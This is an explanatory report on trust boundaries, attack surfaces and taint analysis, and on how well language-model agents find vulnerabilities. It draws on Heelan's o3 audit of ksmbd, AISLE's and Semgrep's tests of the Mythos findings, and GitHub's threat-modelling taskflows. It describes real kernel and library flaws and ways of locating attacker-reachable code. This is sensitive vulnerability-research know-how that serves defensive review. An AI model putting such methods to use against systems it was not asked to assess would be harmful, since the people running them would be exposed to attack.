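# Identifying trust boundaries and attacker-reachable inputs in source code with language-model agents

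## Trust boundaries, entry points, sources and sinks

A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, such as from the internet to a company's server or from an ordinary user's program to the operating system. Most programs take many inputs, but only some cross a trust boundary, and a security review has to establish early which ones do and what code they lead to. A mistake that would be an ordinary bug in code no outsider can reach may let an attacker take control of the machine if it is behind a public network port. Reviewers have long done this work by hand, with help from tools that analyse code without running it, and have more recently begun to give it to language-model agents.

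People use the vocabulary loosely. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* defines trust boundaries as points where the level of trust changes. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, the term is absent from the 2002 edition of a standard Microsoft book on secure coding but appears in the 2003 edition. Microsoft also uses the term "security boundary", which in practice has come to mean a trust boundary the company has long defended. For someone reading source code, crossings from less trusted to more trusted matter most. Which crossings go in that direction depends on the attacker model, which states who the attacker is, what access they start with and what they may send.

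### A small file-sharing server

A hypothetical file-sharing server on a Linux machine lets people with accounts store files and fetch them over the network. It takes input in four places. A request handler listens for network connections on a TCP port and reads commands such as "log in", "upload" and "fetch". A thumbnail loader later opens each uploaded image from disk to make a small preview. A local socket, which connects programs on the same machine, takes commands from administrators. At start-up, the server also reads a configuration file owned by root, the account with full control of the machine.

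Three kinds of attacker can each write to a different set of these. The remote stranger can connect to the port but has no account. The logged-in user has an account on the service. The local unprivileged user can run programs on the machine but has no special rights there and no account on the service. CVSS, the industry's standard scale for the severity of flaws, makes much the same distinctions. In the terms of CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1*, the stranger attacks over the network with no privileges, the logged-in user over the network with low privileges, and the local user locally with low privileges.

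| Input | Remote stranger | Logged-in user | Local unprivileged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP request handler | Yes, up to the login check | Yes, every command | Yes, but only as a stranger |
| Thumbnail loader | No, uploads need an account | Yes | No, the upload folder belongs to the server |
| Administrators' socket | No | No | Only if the socket's permissions allow it |
| Configuration file | No | No | No |

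Several of these cells depend on facts outside the code. If anyone can open an account from the login page, there is little difference between a stranger and a logged-in user, and anyone on the internet can reach the thumbnail loader. (Under CVSS, self-service accounts generally do not count as a privilege requirement.) File permissions determine who can connect to the socket. On Linux, a program needs write permission on a stream socket to connect to it, according to Debian's manual page, so a single mistake in an installation script can let every local user connect without any change to the server's source. If the socket accepts a command for saving new settings, those users can also write to the configuration file through the server.

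Definitions differ on whether a configuration file counts as untrusted input. In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) count any persistent data that a program reads from its environment as an "untrusted data item", and give an email server's configuration files as an example. They weight each item by the damage it could do, divided by the effort of getting the access rights to use it, so a file that only root can write adds little. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Linux Kernel threat model* excludes such files altogether, because nothing that root does in the main system counts as a vulnerability. It also excludes bugs triggered by mounting a maliciously crafted file-system image, because mounting requires privileges and the administrator is responsible for the media. The kernel's rule is more useful for reading code, since a report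 that root can attack root helps nobody, but it assumes that administrators never mount untrusted disks.

The type of an input also doesn't determine who controls it. CodeQL, GitHub's tool for querying code for flaws, treats data from remote sources, such as web requests, as untrusted by default. Users of its Java analysis can add local files, command-line arguments, environment variables and databases (GitHub, *Code scanning is now more adaptable to your codebase*, 2023). If the file-sharing server were written in Java, the default setting would not treat the thumbnail loader's input as untrusted, because the loader reads from disk, even though a logged-in user had just uploaded the image. Adding local files would cover the image, but it would also mark root's configuration file as untrusted.

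Environment variables can also be hard to classify as trusted or untrusted. They usually come from whoever starts a program, but in telnetd, an old remote-login server, a client on the network could set the variable that holds the user's name. The server passed it on unchecked, so attackers could log in as root without a password. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of exposed devices at over 212,000.

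### Names for the parts

An entry point is a function or interface where outside data first enters the program. The server has four: `handle_request`, `load_thumbnail`, `admin_command` and `read_config`. Manadhata and colleagues also call a function an "indirect" entry point if it receives outside data from another function, such as a login routine that gets a password from the function that read it. Below, these functions count as internal code, not entry points.

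The attack surface is all the entry points a given attacker can use and the code reachable from them, so the server has a different attack surface for each attacker. The stranger can reach only the part of `handle_request` that runs before login. The logged-in user can also reach the rest of that function and all of `load_thumbnail`.

A call graph shows which functions can call which others. Here, `load_thumbnail` calls `parse_image`, which picks a decoder for the image's format. The decoder then calls `copy_pixels`, which copies the picture into memory.

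Three more terms come from taint analysis, which follows marked data through a program (a later section covers how). A source is a program point whose value the analyst treats as attacker-controlled. A sink is an operation that is dangerous if it receives such data, and a sanitiser is code that checks or changes data to make it safe for a given sink. For the logged-in user, the file name in a "fetch" command is a source. The call that opens the file is a sink, because a name containing directory steps could lead out of the user's own folder. A function `clean_name` that strips those steps is a sanitiser for that sink, but it does not protect other sinks, such as a shell command that includes the same name.

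Taint analysis cannot show whether a sanitiser is good enough. Four weeks after the telnetd flaw became public, a second one followed. Shakevsky and colleagues attribute it to insufficient sanitisation in the patch for the first.

The taint specification lists the sources, sinks, sanitisers and propagation rules (which functions pass the mark along). Mistakes in it can make an analyser miss unsafe code or flag intended behaviour. Dutta, Lahiri and colleagues (2021), in *InspectJS*, found that CodeQL's list of JavaScript sinks included one database-update function but not a very similar one from the same library, so CodeQL would have missed unsafe uses of the second function. Chow, Schäfer and Pradel (2023), in *Beware of the Unexpected*, give the example of execa, a JavaScript library for running other programs, which has a function with a parameter named `command`. If every library parameter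 counts as a source, an analyser will report that this one ends up in an operating-system command, even though the function is meant to run commands.

### Connected, reachable, controlled, exploitable

A reviewer who finds a suspicious memory copy in the server can easily confuse four claims about it. The copy is connected if the call graph contains a path to it from an entry point. It is reachable if some input the attacker can send makes it run. It is controlled if the attacker also determines the values it works on. It is exploitable if it gives the attacker a new capability, such as running code, reading files or getting past a login. This last definition roughly follows Shakevsky and colleagues.

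A connection between an entry point and a sink takes the least work to establish. For each sink, the tool Antiproof computes R_S, the set of functions from which a chain of calls leads to the sink. It also computes R_E, the set of functions that can be reached through calls from the attacker's entry points. If R_S and R_E share a function, a path runs through it from an entry point to the sink, and Antiproof keeps the sink as a candidate for testing.

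The server has a decoder for an obsolete image format, which `parse_image` calls only if the configuration file enables that format. The format is off by default, so the decoder is connected (the call graph has a path to it) but not reachable (no upload can make it run). *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in the database MongoDB. Version 8.2.6 includes an old copy of Brotli, a compression library with a known flaw, but the default compressors for network messages are snappy, zstd and zlib. The Brotli code becomes reachable if an administrator adds Brotli to that list. *SCARVA* calls the code "reachable" even in the default configuration, where this report would call it "connected". This mistake is common in the literature, so a reader who sees "reachable" in a report should check which of the two its author has shown.

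Call graphs also miss some reachable functions. A static analyser can miss a call, for instance, when the program picks a function by name at run time. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) tests "not reachable" verdicts on Python programs by running the programs. If a function runs despite such a verdict, that proves the verdict wrong. The number of errors found this way is a lower bound, because the tests do not exercise all of the code.

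*Reachable but not controlled.* After each upload, the server stamps a small logo on the thumbnail using a copying routine that never checks lengths. A logged-in user can trigger the routine as often as they like, but the missing check never matters because the logo and its length are constants in the program. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes a machine-readable format in which a supplier declares whether a known flaw affects a product. One permitted reason for "not affected" is that an adversary cannot control the vulnerable code, as in the logo example. The document's examples include a hard-coded variable that keeps user input out and a logging routine that runs only after a hardware malfunction. The logging routine is not reachable in the terms used here, so the official labels do not match the four claims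 exactly.

An attacker can control an input without being able to exploit it. Every image file contains its width and height, which the decoder multiplies to decide how much memory to allocate. Very large numbers would overflow the multiplication and leave the buffer too small. The logged-in user chooses both numbers, but `parse_image` has already rejected any image more than 10,000 pixels wide or high. CISA classifies this as "inline mitigations", where the adversary may influence the vulnerable code but another control blocks the harm. An attack can also fail because the attacker gains nothing from it. If only root can connect to the administrators' socket, a socket command that runs any script the caller names gives root no new privileges. The kernel's threat model likewise excludes a missing argument check that has no immediate consequence.

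All four conditions held for Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Barsch and colleagues use the web server nginx 1.4.7 as their example. A stranger can send the server a message over an encrypted web connection that runs the faulty code and supplies the length that the code fails to check. The reply can then include pieces of the server's memory. CISA points out that programs that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers were safe because they never called the faulty function.

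Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Shakevsky and colleagues call a crash in a test rig a "proof of vulnerability". Such a crash may reveal little about what an attacker could do, because the rig can have privileges that no outsider has. They reserve "proof of exploitability" for an end-to-end attack on a deployed system. Negative claims are even harder to support. Barsch and colleagues regard proving that a flaw is not exploitable as unsolvable in general, so they accept recorded evidence of a fixed version, an operation that no input reaches, or a precondition that does not hold.

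### What an agent is, and what is in doubt

A language-model agent, as the term is used here, is a model that searches, reads and runs code in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a text search or an instruction to compile and run a test. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold (Barsch and colleagues call it a harness), supplies the tools, runs the command and returns the output. The model then issues another command or gives a final answer. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a classifier, which labels a fixed fragment of code it is given. An agent can work on a whole repository, so in principle it could open the file-sharing server's source, find the four inputs, work out who can write to each and trace the inputs through the code. *VEX-Bench* (2026) sets agents a related task, in which they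 must decide whether a known flaw in one of a project's dependencies affects the project and give a reason, such as that the code is not reachable.

Published successes often don't show whether an agent can select the code to examine itself or mostly finds bugs in code that someone else chose. When OpenAI's o3 model found a flaw in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's own file-sharing server, a human had already picked the code. After Anthropic announced the flaws that its Mythos model had found, the security company AISLE isolated the relevant code for several of them and gave it to small, cheap models. According to AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models detected the main FreeBSD flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* reports a test of a Mythos finding in which no model found the flaw when given the entire file. The models came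 closer when given only the function that contained it, but none identified it reliably. Semgrep attributes AISLE's result to prompts that described how the flaw worked. The two companies, which both sell security tools, disagree about how much help the models had, but neither test required a model to work out where an attacker gets in.

Skipping that step weakens the results even when the code-reading is good. In *Needle in the haystack*, the security researcher devansh found that a request to find all vulnerabilities, with no attacker model, produced theoretical flaws "in code paths no attacker could reach". People make the same mistake. A May 2026 *Documentation* patch on the Linux kernel mailing list states that most reports to the kernel's security team are regular bugs, misjudged by people unaware of the threat model, and asks reporters to consider first whether the issue crosses a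 trust boundary.

AISLE's *System Over Model* emphatically claims that a simple system can scan an entire codebase "without being told where to look", and cites bugs in FreeBSD that its maintainers confirmed. This is a vendor's account of its own scanner, but the maintainers' confirmation is real evidence that the scanner found bugs. It is weaker evidence that the scanner can choose where to look, because a scanner that is cheap enough to run can read every file without identifying which inputs an outsider controls.

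## What the human had already chosen in the o3 ksmbd audit

In May 2025, security researcher Sean Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* described how OpenAI's o3 model had found an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw. Each run was a single request with the code pasted in, and o3 had no tools for finding more, so it was not working as an agent. Heelan therefore chose all the code that it saw, and he published enough detail to reconstruct how he chose it.

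### The choices before the first run

The target was ksmbd, the Linux kernel's SMB3 file-sharing server, which Heelan was already auditing by hand when o3 came out. It was a sensible place to look, because outsiders can send it data directly and its memory errors occur inside the kernel. Four months earlier, Doyensec's *ksmbd vulnerability research* (2025) had called it "a great target", although Linux does not enable it by default. Choosing ksmbd narrowed the search from the kernel's tens of millions of lines of code to the about 26,000 in ksmbd's directory.

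Heelan had already found a bug in ksmbd, CVE-2025-37778, and he used it to test the model. It is a use-after-free, meaning the program keeps using memory after releasing it. During a login through Kerberos, a common system for proving identity on company networks, ksmbd can free the record that holds the user's details. If the login then fails, the server may not replace the record, and later code reads the freed memory. Heelan estimated that following a packet from its arrival to the bug would mean reading about 3,300 lines of code.

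He then made the following choices, each of which took some work away from the model.

| Choice | What Heelan decided | What o3 no longer had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ksmbd | Which part of the kernel an outsider can reach |
| Entry point | The handler for the "session setup" command | Which commands a client can send, and which to examine |
| Call depth | Every function up to three calls below the handler | How far to follow the data |
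| Surrounding code | The functions that read a packet, parse it, pick a handler and close the connection | How the handler's data gets its values |
| Attacker model | A short account of ksmbd, its architecture and its threat model | Who the attacker is |
| Bug class | Use-after-free | What kind of mistake to look for |

The call depth is the choice that depends most on already knowing the bug. Heelan picked three because all the code needed to understand the known bug lay within three calls. Someone looking for an unknown bug cannot set the depth that way. They may set it too low and leave out some of the code involved, or so high that the bug is hard to find among the other code.

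He added the packet-reading code because o3 would otherwise have had to guess how various data structures were set up, which he expected to lead to more false reports. His prompt also urged the model to report nothing rather than report a bug that wasn't there. He had not tested whether this instruction helped, and compared it to saying a prayer.

### What o3 found

Heelan ran the session-setup request 100 times. The request was about 3,300 lines long, or 27,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). o3 found the known bug in 8 runs and reported no bug in 66. Heelan counted another 28 reports as false. These figures sum to 102, perhaps because some runs contained more than one report. By these figures, 28 of the 36 bug reports were wrong, a false discovery rate of 78%.

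On the same task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none, compared with 8 for o3. Heelan took this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the counts are too small to establish one. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap at least as wide as 8 against 3 would appear about one time in five if there were no real difference. All three models have since been superseded, but the experiment is still useful because Heelan also varied how much code he supplied.

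In a second set of 100 runs, he gave o3 the handlers for all SMB commands, together with the code for setting up, dispatching and closing connections, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens in total. o3 found the known bug in one run. The drop from 8 runs to 1 is probably real (the same test gives p = 0.035), so choosing the right handler in advance made a large difference.

Among the other reports from these runs, Heelan found a bug he had not known about, CVE-2025-37899. NIST's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025) dates it to 20 May 2025. SMB allows two connections to share one session. When a client logs off on one connection, ksmbd frees the user's record, but a thread serving the other connection may still be using it. To see the problem, a reader has to track two threads running different commands at the same time.

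Nobody had pointed o3 to that bug. Heelan had named the bug class, and the new bug was closely related to the one he was testing for, since both free the same record. But he doesn't mention the logoff handler or shared sessions in his account of the prompt.

He also learned from the report that his fix for the first bug was inadequate. He had suggested clearing the pointer to the record straight after freeing the record. The logoff handler already did that and was still unsafe, because another thread could use the pointer in the short gap between the two steps. When he went back to o3's reports on the first bug, he found that o3 had made the same mistake in some and avoided it in others.

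A human still had to recognise the good report. Heelan estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50, and he had spent weeks or more working with this code before he read the output. Someone new to ksmbd might well have passed over the good report.

The attacker model he supplied was also useful, because professionals disagree about where the attacker is for this bug. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists three severity scores. Red Hat and the US National Vulnerability Database both treat the attacker as local, while the cve.org score treats the attack as coming over the network. The network label fits the code better, since the commands involved arrive over SMB connections. For the Kerberos bug, MITRE's *CVE-2025-37778* (2025) lists a score of 9.8 out of 10 for a remote attacker with no privileges. That score assumes the server allows guest access, which depends on its configuration and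 does not appear in the 3,300 lines.

### How many runs a search needs

A model that finds a bug in only 8% of runs can still be useful, because it can easily be run again. If each run finds the bug with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n runs finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 90% chance, n must be at least ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p). At 8% this gives 27.6, so 28 runs are enough. At 1% it gives 229.1, so it takes 230 runs.

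Both rates are uncertain, and the second is very uncertain. The table uses Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small counts.

| Code supplied | Hits in 100 runs | 95% interval for the rate | Runs for a 90% chance of a hit | Runs at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session-setup handler, 3,300 lines | 8 | 4.1% to 15.0% | 28 | 15 to 55 |
| All handlers, 12,000 lines | 1 | 0.2% to 5.4% | 230 | 42 to about 1,300 |

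Each run on all the handlers also costs more. The 28 short runs take about 0.8 million input tokens, and the 230 long ones take 23 million. Someone who doesn't know which handler contains the bug can't buy the cheap search, but they can go through the handlers one at a time. SMB2, the family of protocols that includes SMB3, has 19 commands. If every handler came to 27,000 tokens and needed 28 runs, covering all of them would take about 14 million tokens. That is still less than 23 million, so a list of entry points would save money even with no hint about which one matters. (The real handlers vary in size, and other bugs would have other rates.)

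All the runs share one prompt and one selection of code, so p may be zero for a bug that depends on a function left out of that selection, in which case no number of runs will find it. A researcher looking for an unknown bug also doesn't know p, so 28 runs without a hit do not show that the code is safe.

False reports also accumulate. At Heelan's rates, 28 runs on the session-setup code would produce about two correct reports and eight wrong ones. At his ratio of 1 correct report to 50 wrong ones, the 230 longer runs would produce two or three correct reports and more than a hundred wrong ones, and someone would have to read them all.

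### Could a tool have made the same choices?

Heelan anticipated the objection that he had helped o3 too much. He wanted to know how o3 would perform inside an automated bug-finding system, and he accepted that hand-picking functions would prove nothing unless such a system could pick them too. He answered that a tool could take each SMB command handler in turn and add the functions it calls.

Once a tool has the name of a handler, it can add the functions below it mechanically, but it first needs a list of handlers. In ksmbd that list is easy to get, because the dispatch code matches each command to its handler, and a program that has located this code can read the handlers from it. In an unfamiliar codebase, a person or tool must first find the dispatch code and recognise that the commands come from outsiders, which Heelan did himself for ksmbd.

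The attack surface also includes code outside the command handlers. The code that reads and parses packets runs before any handler, and o3 saw it only because Heelan had added it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *KSMBD*, the server also passes one family of requests, DCE/RPC, to a separate program outside the kernel. A tool that expanded only the kernel's handlers would miss that program's code.

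The logoff bug is an awkward case for the handler-by-handler method. The logoff handler frees the record, but most of the code that goes on using it is in other handlers. A tool that supplied only the logoff handler and its callees would have left out most of that code. o3 found the bug when it had all the handlers together, although it did worse on the known bug in that setting.

Later in 2025, another researcher, noperator, tried to automate the selection with *slice*. It ran a CodeQL query over ksmbd's whole directory (58 files, 26,400 lines) to find objects that one function frees and another uses. The query returned 1,722 candidates, of which 217 had the free and the use within three calls of each other. GPT-5 mini then checked whether each use could follow the free and involve the same object, which left nine candidates in the first run. GPT-5 examined those nine in depth and kept one,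 the Kerberos bug. The whole process found that bug in 10 out of 10 runs, at an average cost of $3.35.

This is a big improvement on 8 in 100, but GPT-5 was a newer model than o3, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the selection. noperator had still chosen ksmbd, the bug class and the depth of three. CodeQL's ready-made queries for use-after-free had missed the bug, so noperator wrote a broader one, knowing which bug it had to find.

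The query also doesn't address where an attacker gets in. It doesn't need to, because a use-after-free leaves a recognisable pattern, a free in one place and a use in another, and the pattern was rare enough in ksmbd that every instance could be checked. A missing permission check leaves no such pattern, so a reviewer has to know who sends which requests to find one. noperator lists automatically finding promising targets in a large codebase as future work.

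### A scale of assistance

Results like these are hard to compare unless each is reported with its assistance level, meaning how much of the target a person had chosen before the model started. The table is ordered from most help to least.

| Assistance level | What someone has already chosen | What the model still has to find | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated function | The function with the flaw | The mistake | AISLE's first test of small models |
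| Handler with callees | An entry point and the code below it | The path to the mistake | Heelan's 3,300-line runs |
| Fuzz harness | An entry point, fixed by a small program that feeds it inputs | The code those inputs reach, and the mistake | Several benchmarks |
| Whole subsystem | One component of a larger program | The entry points and everything after them | noperator's *slice* |
| Repository, bug class named | The project and the kind of mistake | Which components outsiders can reach | AISLE's scan of the FreeBSD kernel |
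| Repository only | The project | All of the above, including the attacker | Anthropic's own search with Mythos Preview |

Heelan's second experiment covered more than a single handler but less than a whole subsystem: it included every command handler, but its 12,000 lines were less than half of the code in ksmbd's directory. The logoff bug was found in a search of that scope, not of the whole kernel.

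Hints complicate the scale because a prompt can include them at any level. Heelan named the bug class and described the attacker, and noperator named the bug class while supplying the whole subsystem. An account of an experiment should therefore state both what code the model was given and what hints came with it. The fuzz harness's place on the scale is also debatable. A harness fixes the entry point but may lead into a very large program, so it can help less than a whole subsystem of modest size.

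### AISLE's replication of the Mythos findings

In April 2026, AISLE showed that small models could spot some of the Mythos flaws, but readers soon repeated the result without its conditions. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Schneier and David Lie, reported that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's examples with "smaller, cheaper, public AI models" but did not mention that AISLE had isolated the code first.

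For the FreeBSD flaw, AISLE gave each model a single function, `svc_rpc_gss_validate`, which checks credentials for a network file server. It told the models in the prompt that the function handles credentials from the network and that the field `oa_length` comes from the packet. In taint-analysis terms, AISLE had labelled the source. The sink, a memory copy that uses this length, is a few lines down in the same function. The models had to notice that the code never compares the length with the space available, and all eight did.

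The second flaw, in OpenBSD's networking code, was much subtler. *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the prompt suggested considering how two comparison macros behave when sequence numbers wrap around. That hint came close to naming the cause, but only one of the eight models identified the whole flaw.

The perfect score on FreeBSD came partly from some models' tendency to call any code vulnerable. After a reader raised the question, AISLE also gave seven of the models the corrected function, and they recognised it as safe in only 6 of 19 runs. One model, GPT-OSS-120b, was right about both versions in every run. Three others reported the flaw in every run on both versions, so their answers did not show whether it was there.

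AISLE interprets its results to mean that detection is cheap once the code is isolated, and that a good scaffold can isolate it. It says the results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve without such help. AISLE's *System Over Model* then tested this under harder conditions, using a simple scanner that takes one file at a time. First a cheap model writes a briefing on the file, including where untrusted input enters. A second request looks for memory errors, and further rounds try to reject false findings. Given the 1,653-line file that contains the FreeBSD flaw, five of six models found it in at least two of three runs, and five of six correctly cleared the fixed version every time.

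AISLE then scanned about 35,000 files of FreeBSD kernel code. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks. AISLE's staff reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with the help of coding assistants, and some were real bugs. The scanner's prompts focused on memory errors in C and C++.

The other reading is that isolating the code was the hard part. Semgrep's comparison of whole files with single functions supports it. In eight whole-file runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never named the FreeBSD flaw as its main finding, though in seven it reached the right function as a secondary finding. Given only the function, it identified the flaw in all eight runs. GPT-5.4 improved from two of eight runs to all eight. Neither model met Semgrep's strictest standard, which also required details of the overflow's size. On the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 gave at least two of the three parts of the explanation in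 none of the whole-file runs but in eight single-function runs. But Gemini 3.1 Pro missed that flaw in all eight runs even when given only the function.

AISLE's scanner, often using weaker models, did better on the whole FreeBSD file than Semgrep's plain request to find the vulnerability. The briefing, the worked examples in the prompt and the repeated checks evidently partly made up for the missing isolation, at least for a simple flaw. According to the LessWrong essay, AISLE has not claimed the same for the OpenBSD flaw. Replying to the essay, AISLE's Stanislav Fort called the small-model tests "toy experiments" and pointed to the company's full system, which found six flaws in the download tool curl after Mythos had found one. The curl result is better evidence of what AISLE's product can do, but it is separate from the replication.

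An independent rerun helps decide between the two readings. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on a subsystem of about 50 files and 20,000 lines, using two models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, had hallucinated a length check. But when clearbluejar scanned the same file again, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 attempts. The other model, GPT-OSS-20B, kept the flaw in 11 of 14 repeats of the checking stage. The first miss was bad luck, which is easy to mistake for inability after a single run.

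Repetition did not remove the false findings. Gemma's first scan had produced 30 supposedly valid findings, and clearbluejar checked all of them against the source. One was a real bug, but not the one the test was about. clearbluejar then added a stage in which the same model had to trace each finding back to an entry point and check whether the attacker or the kernel set the length. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and the other model's from 21 to 4, though the remaining findings still needed checking by hand. When clearbluejar supplied the FreeBSD flaw as a finding, the new stage kept it in all five trials.

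AISLE is right that high recall is easy to achieve for this flaw, since small models can find it in a whole file if they get several tries. Precision was harder, and it improved when the scaffold made the model work out which data an attacker controls and how that data gets in. Heelan had worked out most of this before the first run of his ksmbd audit, and the prompt in AISLE's first test contained the full answer.

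## Deciding who the attacker is and which inputs are untrusted

An agent needs an attacker model before it can judge any input, and the right model depends on how people install and run the program. Rocket.Chat, a chat server, had an account service that accepted any password because the code never waited for the result of the password check. *How to scan for vulnerabilities*, GitHub's account of its own auditing agents, reports that the flaw affects installations that run the server as a set of separate microservices. In that setup, outsiders can reach the account service through another service, and GitHub's researchers logged in with an arbitrary password. An agent that assumed a different installation could have dismissed the same function as internal code.

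### Evidence in the repository

An agent has to piece the attacker model together from several kinds of evidence, none of which is fully reliable.

| Evidence | What an agent can learn from it | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy | Which attackers the maintainers defend against | Many policies give only an address for reports |
| Manual | Who should be able to use each feature | It may describe an older version |
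| Service files | Which account runs the program and which sockets it opens | Administrators can override them |
| Container manifests | Which ports and folders the program shares with the outside | Some are examples for testing only |
| Default ports and addresses | Whether other machines can connect | A firewall or proxy may stand in between |
| Privilege checks | What rights a caller needs | Another route may skip the check |
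| File ownership | Who can change a file that the program reads | The installer often sets it, outside the repository |
| Comments | What the programmer assumed about a value | The assumption may be wrong |

In the file-sharing server from the first section, a default listening address of 127.0.0.1 would rule out the remote stranger, unless a proxy forwards outside connections. The administrators' socket is harder to assess. If systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines, creates the socket, every local user can connect by default, so the agent would have to notice that the service file lacks a line restricting access.

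Differences between the documentation and the code can be especially useful. According to the documentation for Parse Server, a framework for building app back ends, one of its keys should allow the holder to read everything and write nothing. devansh gave a model descriptions of Parse Server's past vulnerabilities and asked for a threat model, and the model identified incomplete permission checks as the main risk. It then found request handlers that checked for a master key but not whether the key was read-only, which led to three vulnerabilities. Without the documentation, the model would have had little reason to think that the read-only key marked a trust boundary. Past vulnerabilities also show what a project's maintainers accept as a security flaw, but using them steers the search towards kinds of flaw already found.

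Sometimes a program's purpose determines who the attacker is. devansh also audited harden-runner, which watches for unauthorised outgoing connections from the machines that build software on GitHub. In that audit, the attacker could already run code on the build machine, because harden-runner exists to catch such attackers. For most programs, a vulnerability report that required the attacker to already have this access would be worthless.

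### What source code alone cannot settle

A repository rarely records how a particular copy of the program is run, such as whether strangers can open accounts on the file-sharing server, and it often omits the intentions behind the design. In *Demystifying AI Exploits*, guidance from the security consultancy Mandiant, Czarniak (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds a badly configured internal service, where a person still has to ask why the service can read so much of the database. Czarniak says that access to company wikis and design documents only partly helps, because they are often out of date or contradictory.

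An agent can handle such gaps by making its attacker model conditional, as in "strangers can reach the thumbnail loader if anyone can sign up". A maintainer can quickly check that assumption, which would be hidden if the agent wrote only "the thumbnail loader is exposed to the internet".

Another option is to ask the people who maintain the code. Before a round of scans with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in August 2026, 75 project committees at the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects, wrote threat models covering more than 180 repositories. Each threat model described the important components, the boundaries that should hold, what the project trusts by design, what it leaves to whoever runs the software, and what it excludes. The foundation's security team checked every threat model against the code. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation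 scale* reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than scans without one, because Mythos 5 spent less effort rediscovering documented design decisions. It also reports few false positives but gives no rate. These scans are weak evidence that an agent can identify trust boundaries unaided, since people had already approved a description of them.

### Four hard cases

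**A library** gets its inputs from whichever program calls it, and its documentation sets the contract between the two. For example, an image library may require callers to pass the true length of a buffer. If a caller passes the wrong length and the buffer overflows, the caller is at fault. The image bytes are untrusted, however, because callers can be expected to pass on images from strangers. An agent should therefore assume that callers keep to the contract, and distrust any data that the contract lets them take from outside.

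Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of disclosed vulnerabilities lists a flaw in OpenSSL that passes this test. When a signed message contained an empty list of algorithms, the verification function freed an object that belonged to the caller. The caller had used the function correctly, and signed messages often come from strangers.

Many bugs in libraries don't qualify as vulnerabilities. curl is both a download tool and a library that other programs use. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, but probably only a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

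**A configuration or plugin file** is harmless if only the administrator can write it, but people also exchange such files. Anthropic's dashboard includes a flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, that could let lines in a saved connection file run commands. Users get these files by email or from websites, so the "high" severity rating is plausible. The dashboard rates an overflow in OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, as "low". This overflow is in the code that reads profile files, which normally come with the software.

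Plugins are programs, so a malicious plugin that runs commands usually gains nothing new unless the host program has an option to confine it. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes 372 reports that Anthropic's scanner produced for radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. One report concerns patch files that can run shell commands even when the user has turned on the sandbox. Without the sandbox option, this might simply be a feature, but the option gives the user a reason to expect protection from a hostile file.

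**An interface open only to administrators** can still receive untrusted input, depending on what they administer. The administrator of a virtual machine has full control inside it but should have none over the computer that hosts it. Anthropic's dashboard lists a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, through which a virtual machine could make the host access memory out of bounds. Needing root inside the virtual machine would be a poor reason to dismiss the flaw, because cloud companies rent virtual machines to strangers. An outsider may also reach an administrators' web page indirectly, if a malicious site can make an administrator's browser send a request to the page. An agent has to check for protection against such forged requests before it treats the page as trusted.

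A system call may be open to unprivileged users only under some kernel settings. For example, Linux's `bpf` call loads small programs into the kernel, and the `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled` setting determines whether unprivileged users can load even the few types permitted to them. The setting's default depends on the kernel's build configuration. An agent can find the setting and the check that uses it in the source, but not its value on a given machine.

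User namespaces make it harder to decide who the attacker is. They let an ordinary user act as root inside a confined environment, and some kernel permission checks accept that limited kind of root. A check that appears to require an administrator may therefore let any local user through if the Linux distribution allows ordinary users to create namespaces. An accurate attacker model would list "local unprivileged user, if these settings allow it" and name the settings.

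### GitHub Security Lab's taskflows

Some tools avoid the question by fixing one attacker for every project, as OpenAnt does with an attacker who has only a web browser. GitHub's Security Lab has a model work out the answer for each program. Its "taskflows" are files that list tasks for a model, with a prompt for each, and the scaffold saves the results in a database for later tasks. Four tasks build the threat model:

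1. The model divides the repository into components by function, because one repository may hold several programs with different trust boundaries.
2. For each component, it records the entry points and how untrusted input reaches them. Libraries and applications have separate instructions.
3. It adds details for web entry points, such as the path and type of request.
4. It records what a user can do in normal operation, and so what privileges that user already has.

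The fourth task helps the model reject flaws that don't let the attacker do anything new, such as a command injection in a tool that already runs any script its user supplies.

The model then suggests kinds of flaw that each component might have. A separate task, with a fresh context, audits the suggestions. Its prompt describes them as unverified and allows the model to conclude that nothing is wrong. To report a vulnerability, the model must cite files and line numbers, describe a realistic attack and state what the attacker gains. The attack must not depend on stolen credentials.

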